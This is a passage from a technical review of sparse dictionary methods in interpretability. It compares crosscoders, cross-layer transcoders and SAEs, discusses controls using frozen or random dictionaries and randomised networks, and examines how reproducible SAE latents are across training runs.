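Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a model, and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same sparsity coefficient for both, and designed the crosscoder's penalty so that its loss would be comparable with the SAEs' total loss. They then varied the number of latents and the length of training to find the best dictionary size for each compute budget. The winner depended on what they held equal:

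| Held equal | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of latents | Error plus sparsity penalty, summed over layers | Crosscoder much better |
| Training compute | The same | SAEs better; the crosscoder needed about twice the compute at large budgets |
| Neither; best dictionaries from a range of compute budgets | Error against L0, summed over layers | Crosscoder much better |

The first comparison favours the crosscoder because it has 18 times as many parameters for the same number of latents. The second comparison corrects for this by matching compute, which allows the SAEs 18 times as many latents in total. The crosscoder then does worse, but only by a factor of two, so it must be exploiting a lot of duplication between layers.

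The crosscoder's advantage is clearest in the third comparison, which counts active latents across the whole model. The advantage is much smaller for someone studying a single layer.

The separate decoder vectors seem to be necessary, because a dictionary with one fixed direction per concept could not represent how the directions change across layers. Most latents wrote most strongly to one layer and more weakly to those before and after it, and their directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where they still wrote strongly.

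Lindsey and colleagues also tried designs meant to use less compute. When they restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, no window size was clearly best, and the restricted crosscoders did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. In another version, each latent read from one layer and wrote to that layer and all later ones. This used compute slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder, but its performance for a given dictionary size lagged by a factor of three to four.

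McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training by initializing crosscoders from trained SAEs. They took latents from the earliest layer first, then skipped any from later layers that closely matched one they had already chosen. After further training, the crosscoder's decoder vectors were still fairly close to their initial values, so ordinary SAEs may already contain much of what a crosscoder learns, with duplicates across layers. Even with this shortcut, they trained crosscoders on only four layers of each Gemma 3 model, and CLTs only for the two smallest models.

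### How many layers drive a latent?

A latent that writes to many layers doesn't necessarily depend on many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a paper presented at the ICML conference, measured the two separately. For each latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, they set that layer's input to the crosscoder to zero and recorded the average proportional change in the latent's value, $S_i^\ell$. The latent's *functional coherence* is

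$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

It ranges from 1, when the latent depends on a single layer, to the number of layers, when it depends on all of them equally. Suppose removing layer 5 eliminates a latent's activity, removing either layer 4 or layer 6 halves it, and removing any other layer has no effect. The coherence is then $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/1 = 2$. *Norm coherence* applies the same formula to the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors, so it measures how widely the latent writes across layers.

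Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers in each of four models. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 out of 8, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. A typical latent therefore wrote to nearly all the layers, while one or two layers determined its activity.

A low functional coherence score could have a harmless explanation, although they regard it as a failure. If a concept persists through eight layers, a latent can read it from whichever layer shows it most clearly and still reconstruct it in all eight. Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latents read from one layer by design. Low functional coherence is a problem only if the latents are also worse in other ways.

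In these experiments they usually were. The table gives average F1 scores on six sparse-probing tasks, with reconstruction error in brackets. The last two columns show variants of the fmxcoder, the proposed replacement. The errors are in each model's own units, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Model | SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
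| GPT-2 small | 65.7 (0.53) | 67.6 (0.64) | 78.3 (0.32) | 73.5 (0.33) |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 (0.03) | 47.4 (0.05) | 74.3 (0.03) | 68.1 (0.03) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 (0.22) | 47.0 (0.31) | 78.4 (0.22) | 71.2 (0.23) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 (1.58) | 51.2 (3.29) | 81.9 (2.03) | 73.0 (2.07) |

The fmxcoder makes two changes. In a standard crosscoder, nothing ties a latent's weights in one layer to its weights in another. The fmxcoder gives each coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ a small matrix, and computes each encoder weight from their product:

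$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell).$$

The decoder has the same form. All latents share the layer matrices $C_\ell$, so changing one matrix affects every latent. Demou and colleagues chose the matrix sizes to give the fmxcoder as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

The second change is masking, which gives each layer's activations a 5% chance of being hidden from the encoder during training. The fmxcoder still has to reconstruct the hidden activations. A latent that depends on one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours latents that draw on several.

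Masking roughly doubled functional coherence on Pythia-410M, while the shared matrices alone left it unchanged. But the version without masking had a higher F1 score on all four models, and its error was equal or slightly lower. So most of the improvement came from sharing weights across layers, and making latents depend on more layers reduced the probing scores. This is evidence against low coherence being the reason for the standard crosscoder's poor results.

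The comparison with SAEs also puts crosscoders at a disadvantage. All the dictionaries had 16,384 latents, with about 64 active per token, but a crosscoder's 64 describe eight layers, while eight SAEs would use 512. At 21 bits per latent, the crosscoder saves about 9,400 bits per token. On Gemma 2 2B, its error was about twice the SAE's. If that is typical of all eight layers and the extra error is spread evenly, correcting it would take up to about 9,800 bits, enough to cancel the saving. On GPT-2 small, the correction would take only about 840 bits, so the crosscoder would still need far fewer bits in total than the SAEs. The fmxcoder needs fewer bits than the SAEs on both models. These results come from single training runs, and the correction estimates are rough.

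### Are shared latents as easy to describe?

Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, but did not test this systematically. Controlled comparisons of the two on the same autointerp test are hard to find.

In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same screen to crosscoder and TopK SAE latents from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, keeping only those whose activation rose above 15 in at least four different contexts. About 200 crosscoder latents passed, compared with more than 3,000 from the TopK SAE. But the screen depends on activation strength, and a crosscoder's activations may be on a different scale because they add up contributions from several layers. Shi and colleagues suspect that a lower threshold would suit the crosscoder better. They also warn that their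 crosscoder, which they built without official code, may not show what the method can do.

Their own alternative avoids most of the extra decoders. A small router chooses one layer for each token, and a single SAE, shared by all the layers, reconstructs the activity there. With 64 active latents, this SAE had 22.5% more latents that passed the screen than ordinary SAEs, and its interpretability scores were 22.3% higher. But it describes only the chosen layer for each token, so it captures less than a crosscoder does.

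Other studies have run parts of the necessary test. Demou and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to sort latents into those with a shared meaning and those that followed a surface pattern, such as digits or closing brackets. On Gemma 2 2B, it found 405 meaningful latents in the standard crosscoder and 3,319 in the fmxcoder with masking, but they didn't have it judge any SAEs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the standard detection test on latents shared between two models, and counts a latent as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8. *Group-SAE* (2024) applies detection and fuzzing to both ordinary SAEs and SAEs that each serve a group of layers, and crosscoders need the same kind of comparison. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs and crosscoders for the same models, but reported autointerp scores only for the SAEs.

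Training the dictionaries under similar conditions is feasible. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs in one codebase, with the same training text and the same width per layer. They brought the CLT's number of active latents within 5% of their own method's. They couldn't match parameter counts because the CLT has extra decoders, so they report training time instead. They evaluated how well latents correspond between adjacent layers and how well they steer the model. Running an autointerp test on the same dictionaries would provide most of the missing comparison.

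### Cross-layer transcoders against neurons

The evidence is better for CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with neurons and with per-layer transcoders (one ordinary transcoder for each layer), mostly in an 18-layer model. They matched the two kinds of transcoder on the total number of latents, up to 10 million. Each CLT latent in this model writes to nine layers on average, so the CLT had about nine times as many decoder vectors.

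One test replaced every MLP at once and checked whether the model's most likely next token stayed the same. It excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gave the same token 50% of the time, and per-layer transcoders of equal size did worse. The CLT's result is impressive given that errors accumulate through the whole network, but the replacement still often behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

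The thresholded neurons in this comparison share a single cut-off for the whole model. Raising it leaves neurons that are easier to describe but loses their main advantage, which is that the full set of neurons would match the model's next token every time. The cut-off removes all negative activations and many weak ones that may matter a lot in total. It may also suit some layers much better than others if typical activation strength varies between layers.

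The CLTs beat the per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error, L0 and two automated measures of interpretability, and both beat the thresholded neurons by a wide margin. The largest CLT left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with 88 active latents per token. These results are good evidence that latents are better than neurons when both have to be sparse, but we can't infer from them how circuits built from unthresholded neurons would compare.

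### Why shorter paths score better

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the circuits that each method produced. Their graphs trace influence from the words of a prompt, through active latents, to the predicted token. Where the reconstruction is wrong, an error node supplies the missing part, which nobody can interpret. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from sources other than error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the prediction that comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes.

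They give one prompt as an illustration, and another to illustrate path length, the average number of steps from the prompt to the prediction. These are individual examples, not averages over many prompts:

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length (a different prompt) | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The two methods are almost equal on completeness, so a single step is about equally well explained in both graphs. The difference in path length can account for the large gap in replacement scores. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% survives the CLT's 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step, about 40% survives the other method's 3.7 steps. The figures come from different prompts, so their close agreement with the replacement scores is partly luck, but it suggests that the CLT scores higher mainly because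 it takes fewer steps.

A graph with fewer steps is an advantage only if the model takes fewer steps too. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it may not, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activated one another, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged these into latents in layer 1. The merged version is much easier to read, and a missing latent is less likely to break the chain. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and latents for the two then reinforced each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues warn that if the model does work this way, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism.

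Interventions give some idea of how serious the problem is. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the CLT-based replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew significantly over further layers.

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that CLT training encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. Twelve decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, so a latent that writes equally to 12 layers incurs less than a third of the penalty for 12 separate latents. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty also levels off for strongly active latents, so further decoders add even less to it.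 The penalty therefore grows much more slowly with extra decoders than the parameter count does, and early latents can take over computation that the model does in later layers.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a network's outputs without learning the steps the network uses to compute them. This happened with a two-layer network built to compute "exactly one of $a$ and $b$, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$". The network's first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The CLT reproduced every output perfectly without ever activating a latent in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. Per-layer transcoders learned both steps.

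There are signs of the same bias in real models, although a table that small is much easier to learn than anything comparable in a language model. On GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B recites a software licence. The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown and that the CLT's graph could be the accurate one.

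They suggest measuring each decoder vector's length separately and adding the lengths, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, so that 12 decoders would incur the full penalty. One reader of their post tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers, so this change may not be enough to fix the problem.

### Sharing one budget across layers

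The cost of a CLT also depends on how it distributes its active latents across layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. When a simple TopK rule allowed ten active latents in every layer, the unexplained variance ranged from under 4% in the last layer to over 40% in layers 15 to 19. The paper's method instead ranks the latents from all layers together, by how much each would write in total, and keeps the top 360 for each token.

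| Method | Active latents | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The shared budget moved active latents to the difficult middle layers. Layer 16 received about 14 on average, and the last layer received fewer than one. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the final nine. JumpReLU can also distribute its latents unevenly, but it did worse in every layer, and 41% of its latents never activated over about 8 million tokens.

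Sharing the budget of active latents across layers improves overall accuracy only slightly, but it takes few extra bits. The code must now specify how many latents are active in each layer, which adds about 100 bits per token to roughly 7,000. Those bits could instead encode about five more active latents. By Zhuo and colleagues' scaling law, that would reduce the unexplained variance by only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.57 from sharing the budget.

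The higher replacement score is harder to interpret. Layer 3 received nearly 14 active latents even though its output was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with Lange and colleagues' finding that early latents can write to later layers with little extra penalty. Some of the gain could therefore come from the same shortcuts.

They compared their method only with other CLTs. Their decoder has a set of vectors for each of 666 pairs of layers, about 89 billion numbers in total, to explain a model with 8 billion parameters. The decoders of per-layer transcoders of the same width would need fewer than 5 billion. With the same total number of parameters, including encoders, per-layer transcoders could have almost ten times as many latents. This would probably make them more accurate, but there would be more latents to describe.

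## How well do dictionaries with random parts score?

Most of the comparisons so far rest on reconstruction accuracy, autointerp scores and sparse probing. A trained SAE might do well on these because it has learned something about the network, because it is very large, or because ordinary text has patterns that almost any dictionary would pick up. One way to test whether learning explains the result is to score a dictionary that can't have learned the network's features. If it does as well as a trained SAE, a high score alone doesn't show that the SAE has learned them.

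As controls, researchers have fixed part of a dictionary at random values and trained the rest on a normal model, to test whether the score depends on what the dictionary learns. They have also trained ordinary SAEs on models with random weights, as Bricken and colleagues did with their shuffled transformer, to test whether the score depends on what the *network* has learned.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

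In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. For each ordinary SAE, they also trained three restricted versions with the same width, target L0 and amount of training text (500 million tokens).

In the **frozen decoder** version, each latent writes in a fixed random direction, and training determines only when the latent is active. In the **frozen encoder** version, each latent reads from a fixed random direction, and training sets its threshold and the direction it writes in. The **soft-frozen decoder** also starts from random directions, but training can move them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

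One of the four tests, RAVEL, measures whether a researcher can edit one fact in a model without disturbing related ones. Suppose the model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, replaces some of Paris's latent values with Tokyo's, and puts the decoded result back into the residual stream. Ideally, the model now completes the prompt with "Japan" but still continues "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The Cause score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute, the Isolation score is the share that leave other attributes alone, and the RAVEL score is their average.

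In the version that Karvonen and colleagues built for SAEBench, an optimiser, rather than the researcher, chooses which latents to copy. It learns from 7,000 examples about cities and Nobel laureates, and its choice is tested on 3,000 new ones. A more flexible method, which also learns its own directions from labelled examples, scores 0.87.

A RAVEL score is impressive only if it is some way above 0.5, because two trivial edits would each average about 0.5. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation. Copying every latent would turn Paris into Tokyo altogether, so it would score about 1 on Cause and 0 on Isolation.

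These are the results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random starts:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

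Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls "match" trained SAEs. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens, they report control scores of 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. But no single control achieved both scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL.

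Their significance tests also show more of a difference than the word "match" suggests. They made 30 comparisons on each measure, across both models and both SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent and in 20 on RAVEL. With only three random starts per dictionary, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons.

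### Why random directions reconstruct so well

A rough calculation helps show how random directions can explain 58% of the variance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a typical vector, so using it removes about 0.8% of the squared error. Repeating this 160 times, each time choosing the best direction for what remains, leaves a little over a quarter of the error. Searching a random dictionary this way could therefore explain more than 70% of the variance even in pure noise.

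An SAE's one-step encoder can't search like this, which is probably one reason the frozen decoder does worse. The calculation also depends heavily on L0. With 32 active directions instead of 160, the same search would explain only about 23%. Korznikov and colleagues tested L0 values between 80 and 320, so their results don't show that random directions would do nearly as well in the much sparser dictionaries some other studies use.

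The frozen decoder in the table also benefited from the data, because its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. More of them therefore pointed where the activations vary most. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell to 0.46. On Llama with JumpReLU, however, the dictionary that started from covariance-based directions explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.50, the same as guessing.

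### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder produced most of the close matches, but "random" is a misleading description of it. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, and it accounts for $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the squared length.

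The soft-frozen decoder can't have aligned closely with the model's features, but it could have aligned partially. Korznikov and colleagues infer that it can't have aligned, because they calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. Partial alignment is possible because almost every direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a latent's starting direction $r$. The latent can therefore move until it has a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any feature, whereas two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

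Their own tests with tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters. A BatchTopK SAE with a completely frozen decoder, its directions drawn uniformly at random, explained 43% of the variance. Letting each direction's cosine with its starting point fall to 0.95, which frees about a tenth of its squared length, raised this to 69%. That closed about 60% of the gap to the fully trained SAE, which explained 85%. A limit of 0.8 raised the variance explained to 79%.

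Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasise how little the other scores changed when they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95. Probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. This is a fair point for probing, because the completely frozen decoder did just as well. But the frozen decoder scored only 0.56 on RAVEL, so most of the improvement over it came from the small amount of movement that the tighter limit still allowed.

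They suspect that ordinary SAE training is "lazy" in a similar way, adjusting random directions slightly rather than finding new ones. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 of an eventual 0.86 after only 5% of training, while most decoder directions were still close to where they began. This shows that an SAE can achieve good reconstruction before its directions have moved far. But they report the directions only for the first tenth of training, so we don't know how far the directions eventually move.

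### Which part does each test examine?

Freezing the decoder is a weak control for autointerp and sparse probing, because both depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and it is still trained in both frozen-decoder versions, so the frozen-encoder version is a stricter control.

For autointerp, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each dictionary and then took the detection test, where guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.88, almost the same as the trained SAE's 0.90. (Korznikov and colleagues chart the frozen decoder's score but don't give the number.) But only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Autointerp scores therefore drop when the encoder is random, but barely change when the decoder is restricted.

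Even 30% is a lot for latents that read random directions. Examples from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder dictionaries include latents for sports team names and words expressing kindness. The 30% figure seems high compared with the randomly initialised SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested, which scored close to chance on average, though a share above a threshold isn't directly comparable with an average. The frozen encoder's learned thresholds may help, although adding a bias and a ReLU did little for single random directions in the early experiments on Pythia-70M.

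Almost any control will score fairly well on sparse probing. At the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues scored about 0.65 by probing the residual stream's own coordinates, without a dictionary. The trained SAEs here reached 0.70 to 0.72 with one latent. A researcher also picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in such a large dictionary will track a concept by chance. The differences are larger with five latents per concept, and the soft-frozen JumpReLU dictionary then scores ten points below the trained one.

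RAVEL uses the decoder, and freezing it clearly lowers the score. Assuming that doing nothing scores 0.5, the trained JumpReLU SAE gains 0.22 at layer 12 and the frozen decoder gains 0.05, or 0.09 with evenly drawn directions. The soft-frozen decoder gains slightly more than the trained SAE, but the difference is smaller than the variation between random starts.

The matches at the other two locations don't show whether the trained SAEs had learned real features. At layer 19 of Gemma, every dictionary, including the trained SAEs, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. At layer 16 of Llama, the JumpReLU dictionaries scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The edits hardly worked with any of these dictionaries, so a control could match the trained SAE without doing anything useful.

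### Training an SAE on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the transformer instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some SAEs received activations from the trained model, and others from the same model before any training. For two further versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Only one of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

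They also included a case with nothing for an SAE to find, in which they kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred. The word "stop", for example, would enter the model as one vector in one sentence and an unrelated vector in the next.

Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents from each SAE and to perform the fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the fresh-vector control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Trained and randomised models still scored broadly alike when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size in Pythia-160M.

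The contrast with the fresh-vector control suggests why the random models scored so well. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, and traces of that vector remain in later layers, so an SAE can learn a latent for "stop". That latent is easy to describe correctly as "the word *stop*", but the description is about the text, and the latent can exist even if the network has learned nothing.

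Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of the argument. If the input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but keeps the sparse coefficients $z$, so an SAE may still be able to find $z$. In small experiments, they found that a random MLP could even make its input easier to reconstruct sparsely. They don't settle whether random transformers mainly preserve structure that was already in the text or add some of their own.

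Trained and randomised models did differ in how a latent's activity was spread over different tokens, measured by the entropy of this distribution. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on a single token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

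However, high entropy alone doesn't make a latent abstract. Entropy was consistently high in the fresh-vector control, where the latents had no describable pattern. A latent looks like a learned concept only if it activates on many different tokens and someone can describe what those tokens have in common.

### Why SAEBench found a difference

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the trained model and on the same model before training. The SAEs from the trained model scored higher on most measures, and by a wide margin on sparse probing. The SAEs from the untrained model did about as well as, or worse than, probing that model's residual stream directly.

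The margin was also wide on spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then suppress the latents most closely tied to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. This works only if the SAE has separate latents for gender and profession.

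These results nearly agree with those of Heap and colleagues on autointerp, where Karvonen and colleagues found only a slight lead for the trained model. The large differences came from tests of particular concepts, such as sentiment and profession, which Heap and colleagues did not run. A latent for one word in a random network can get an excellent autointerp score, but it detects a profession poorly because people describe a profession in many different words.

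Three differences in design could explain the slight lead that remains. Karvonen and colleagues used a form of detection, whereas Heap and colleagues mostly report fuzzing. Pythia-1B is also smaller than the model in which the overlap was clearest. Finally, Karvonen and colleagues tested only the untrained starting state. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, that state resembled the trained model less than the versions with rescaled random weights did.

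The SAEBench scoring method may also have made the difference look smaller. For each latent, the judge decides whether it is active in each of 14 passages, ten of them drawn at random. The latent would usually be inactive in all ten, in which case a judge that always answered "inactive" would get 71% right. Any real difference between the two models has to show up between 71% and 100%.

When Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the whole residual stream for the concept tests, accuracy was 94% in the trained model and 84% in the random one. A random network preserves enough information about the words in a text to identify many concepts, but less than a trained network does. The trained model therefore scored higher partly because more information was available to its SAE. The test is still a fair check on the metric, because a good metric should give a lower score when there is less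 to find.

SAEs from the random model scored higher than those from the trained model on one measure, targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether suppressing the latents tied to one category worsens only that category's probe. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into this result, because the score measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and the random model's probes started from a much lower accuracy. They designed most of their tests for comparing SAEs on the same model.

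### What the scores can still support

These controls weaken particular inferences from the scores more than they weaken the case for SAEs themselves. A trained SAE and a soft-frozen one could both contain useful latents, and a latent for a single word correctly describes something in a random network. Heap and colleagues say their results don't rule out SAEs learning more from trained transformers than from random ones.

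Autointerp scores do distinguish some kinds of units. In the same appendix as the random-model check, Karvonen and colleagues report that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 scored well above MLP neurons, principal components and the residual stream's coordinates. The earlier rankings are therefore still evidence about which units are easier to describe, but the controls undermine the conclusion that the easiest units to describe must be the ones the network learned to use.

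Keeping the decoder close to random directions lowered BatchTopK's autointerp score by only 0.02. If two SAE designs differ by that amount, the score gives little reason to think that one has found better directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside every new design and comparing their scores separately on each measure. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, which gives more direct evidence about whether SAEs find the right units. SAEs that reconstructed this data well often recovered its features poorly.

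No one can yet make this comparison for transcoders and crosscoders, the closest alternatives to SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues did not run the frozen controls on either, and they consider the design of suitable controls an open problem because the training objectives differ. A crosscoder control also requires choosing how a latent's random directions relate across layers, because drawing them independently for each layer would remove the gradual drift that trained crosscoders show.

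A frozen transcoder seems easier to build, and it could help explain the 11-point lead on fuzzing that transcoders had over SAEs in Pythia-160M. One could give the transcoder and the SAE frozen random encoders, so that the transcoder reads random directions in the MLP's input and the SAE reads random directions in its output. If the transcoder kept most of its lead, the advantage would come mainly from the MLP's input being easier to describe, rather than from what the transcoder's encoder had learned.

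## Would a second sparse autoencoder find the same units?

A frozen dictionary tests whether a score depends on learning. To test whether the latents depend on the random start, a researcher can retrain the SAE from a different one and check whether the same latents appear. If a latent for contract law appears in one run but not the next, she can still use it, but she can't say it belongs to a unique set of units in the model, because a different random start produced a different set.

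Repeating the analysis on the same model and data gives the same neurons and the same principal components, except that a component's sign can flip and components with equal variance are not unique. The units an SAE finds, however, depend on its random seed, width, sparsity and training text.

### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP output in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Latents come in no particular order, so they had to be paired before they could be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one SAE a unique partner in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the directions that latents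 read and once on the directions that latents write. They counted a pair as shared only if both matchings chose it and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, two runs shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. These numbers are not very precise, since an earlier post by EleutherAI reported 53% for the same Pythia layer, width and amount of text. The threshold is also not especially strict, because directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

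With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents must reappear in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

Some of the missing latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, though, and latents that recurred in more runs had higher detection scores on average.

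### Which designs are more stable?

Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and so did TopK dictionaries with a larger $k$. Longer training increased the overlap. The activation function also mattered. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the clearest numbers in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. All the SAEs below have 16,384 latents.

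| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design is the most stable, but it uses 91 active latents to reach about the same accuracy as TopK with 32. At 7 bits per activation strength, its codes take about 1,900 bits per token, compared with about 670 for TopK.

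In the final version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK is less stable because its output jumps when a latent enters or leaves the top $k$, which makes good solutions harder to find. That can't be the whole explanation, because JumpReLU's output also jumps, yet JumpReLU is more stable than TopK at a similar L0.

More training data reduces the unstable share only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Reconstruction quality levels off with much less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller datasets with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the latents matched under Paulo and Belrose's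 definition. With 50 million tokens, 29% of the latents matched.

Independent runs might agree even less. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. Its SAEs all started from one seed, which may partly explain why latents in neighbouring layers resemble each other.

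### What changes from run to run

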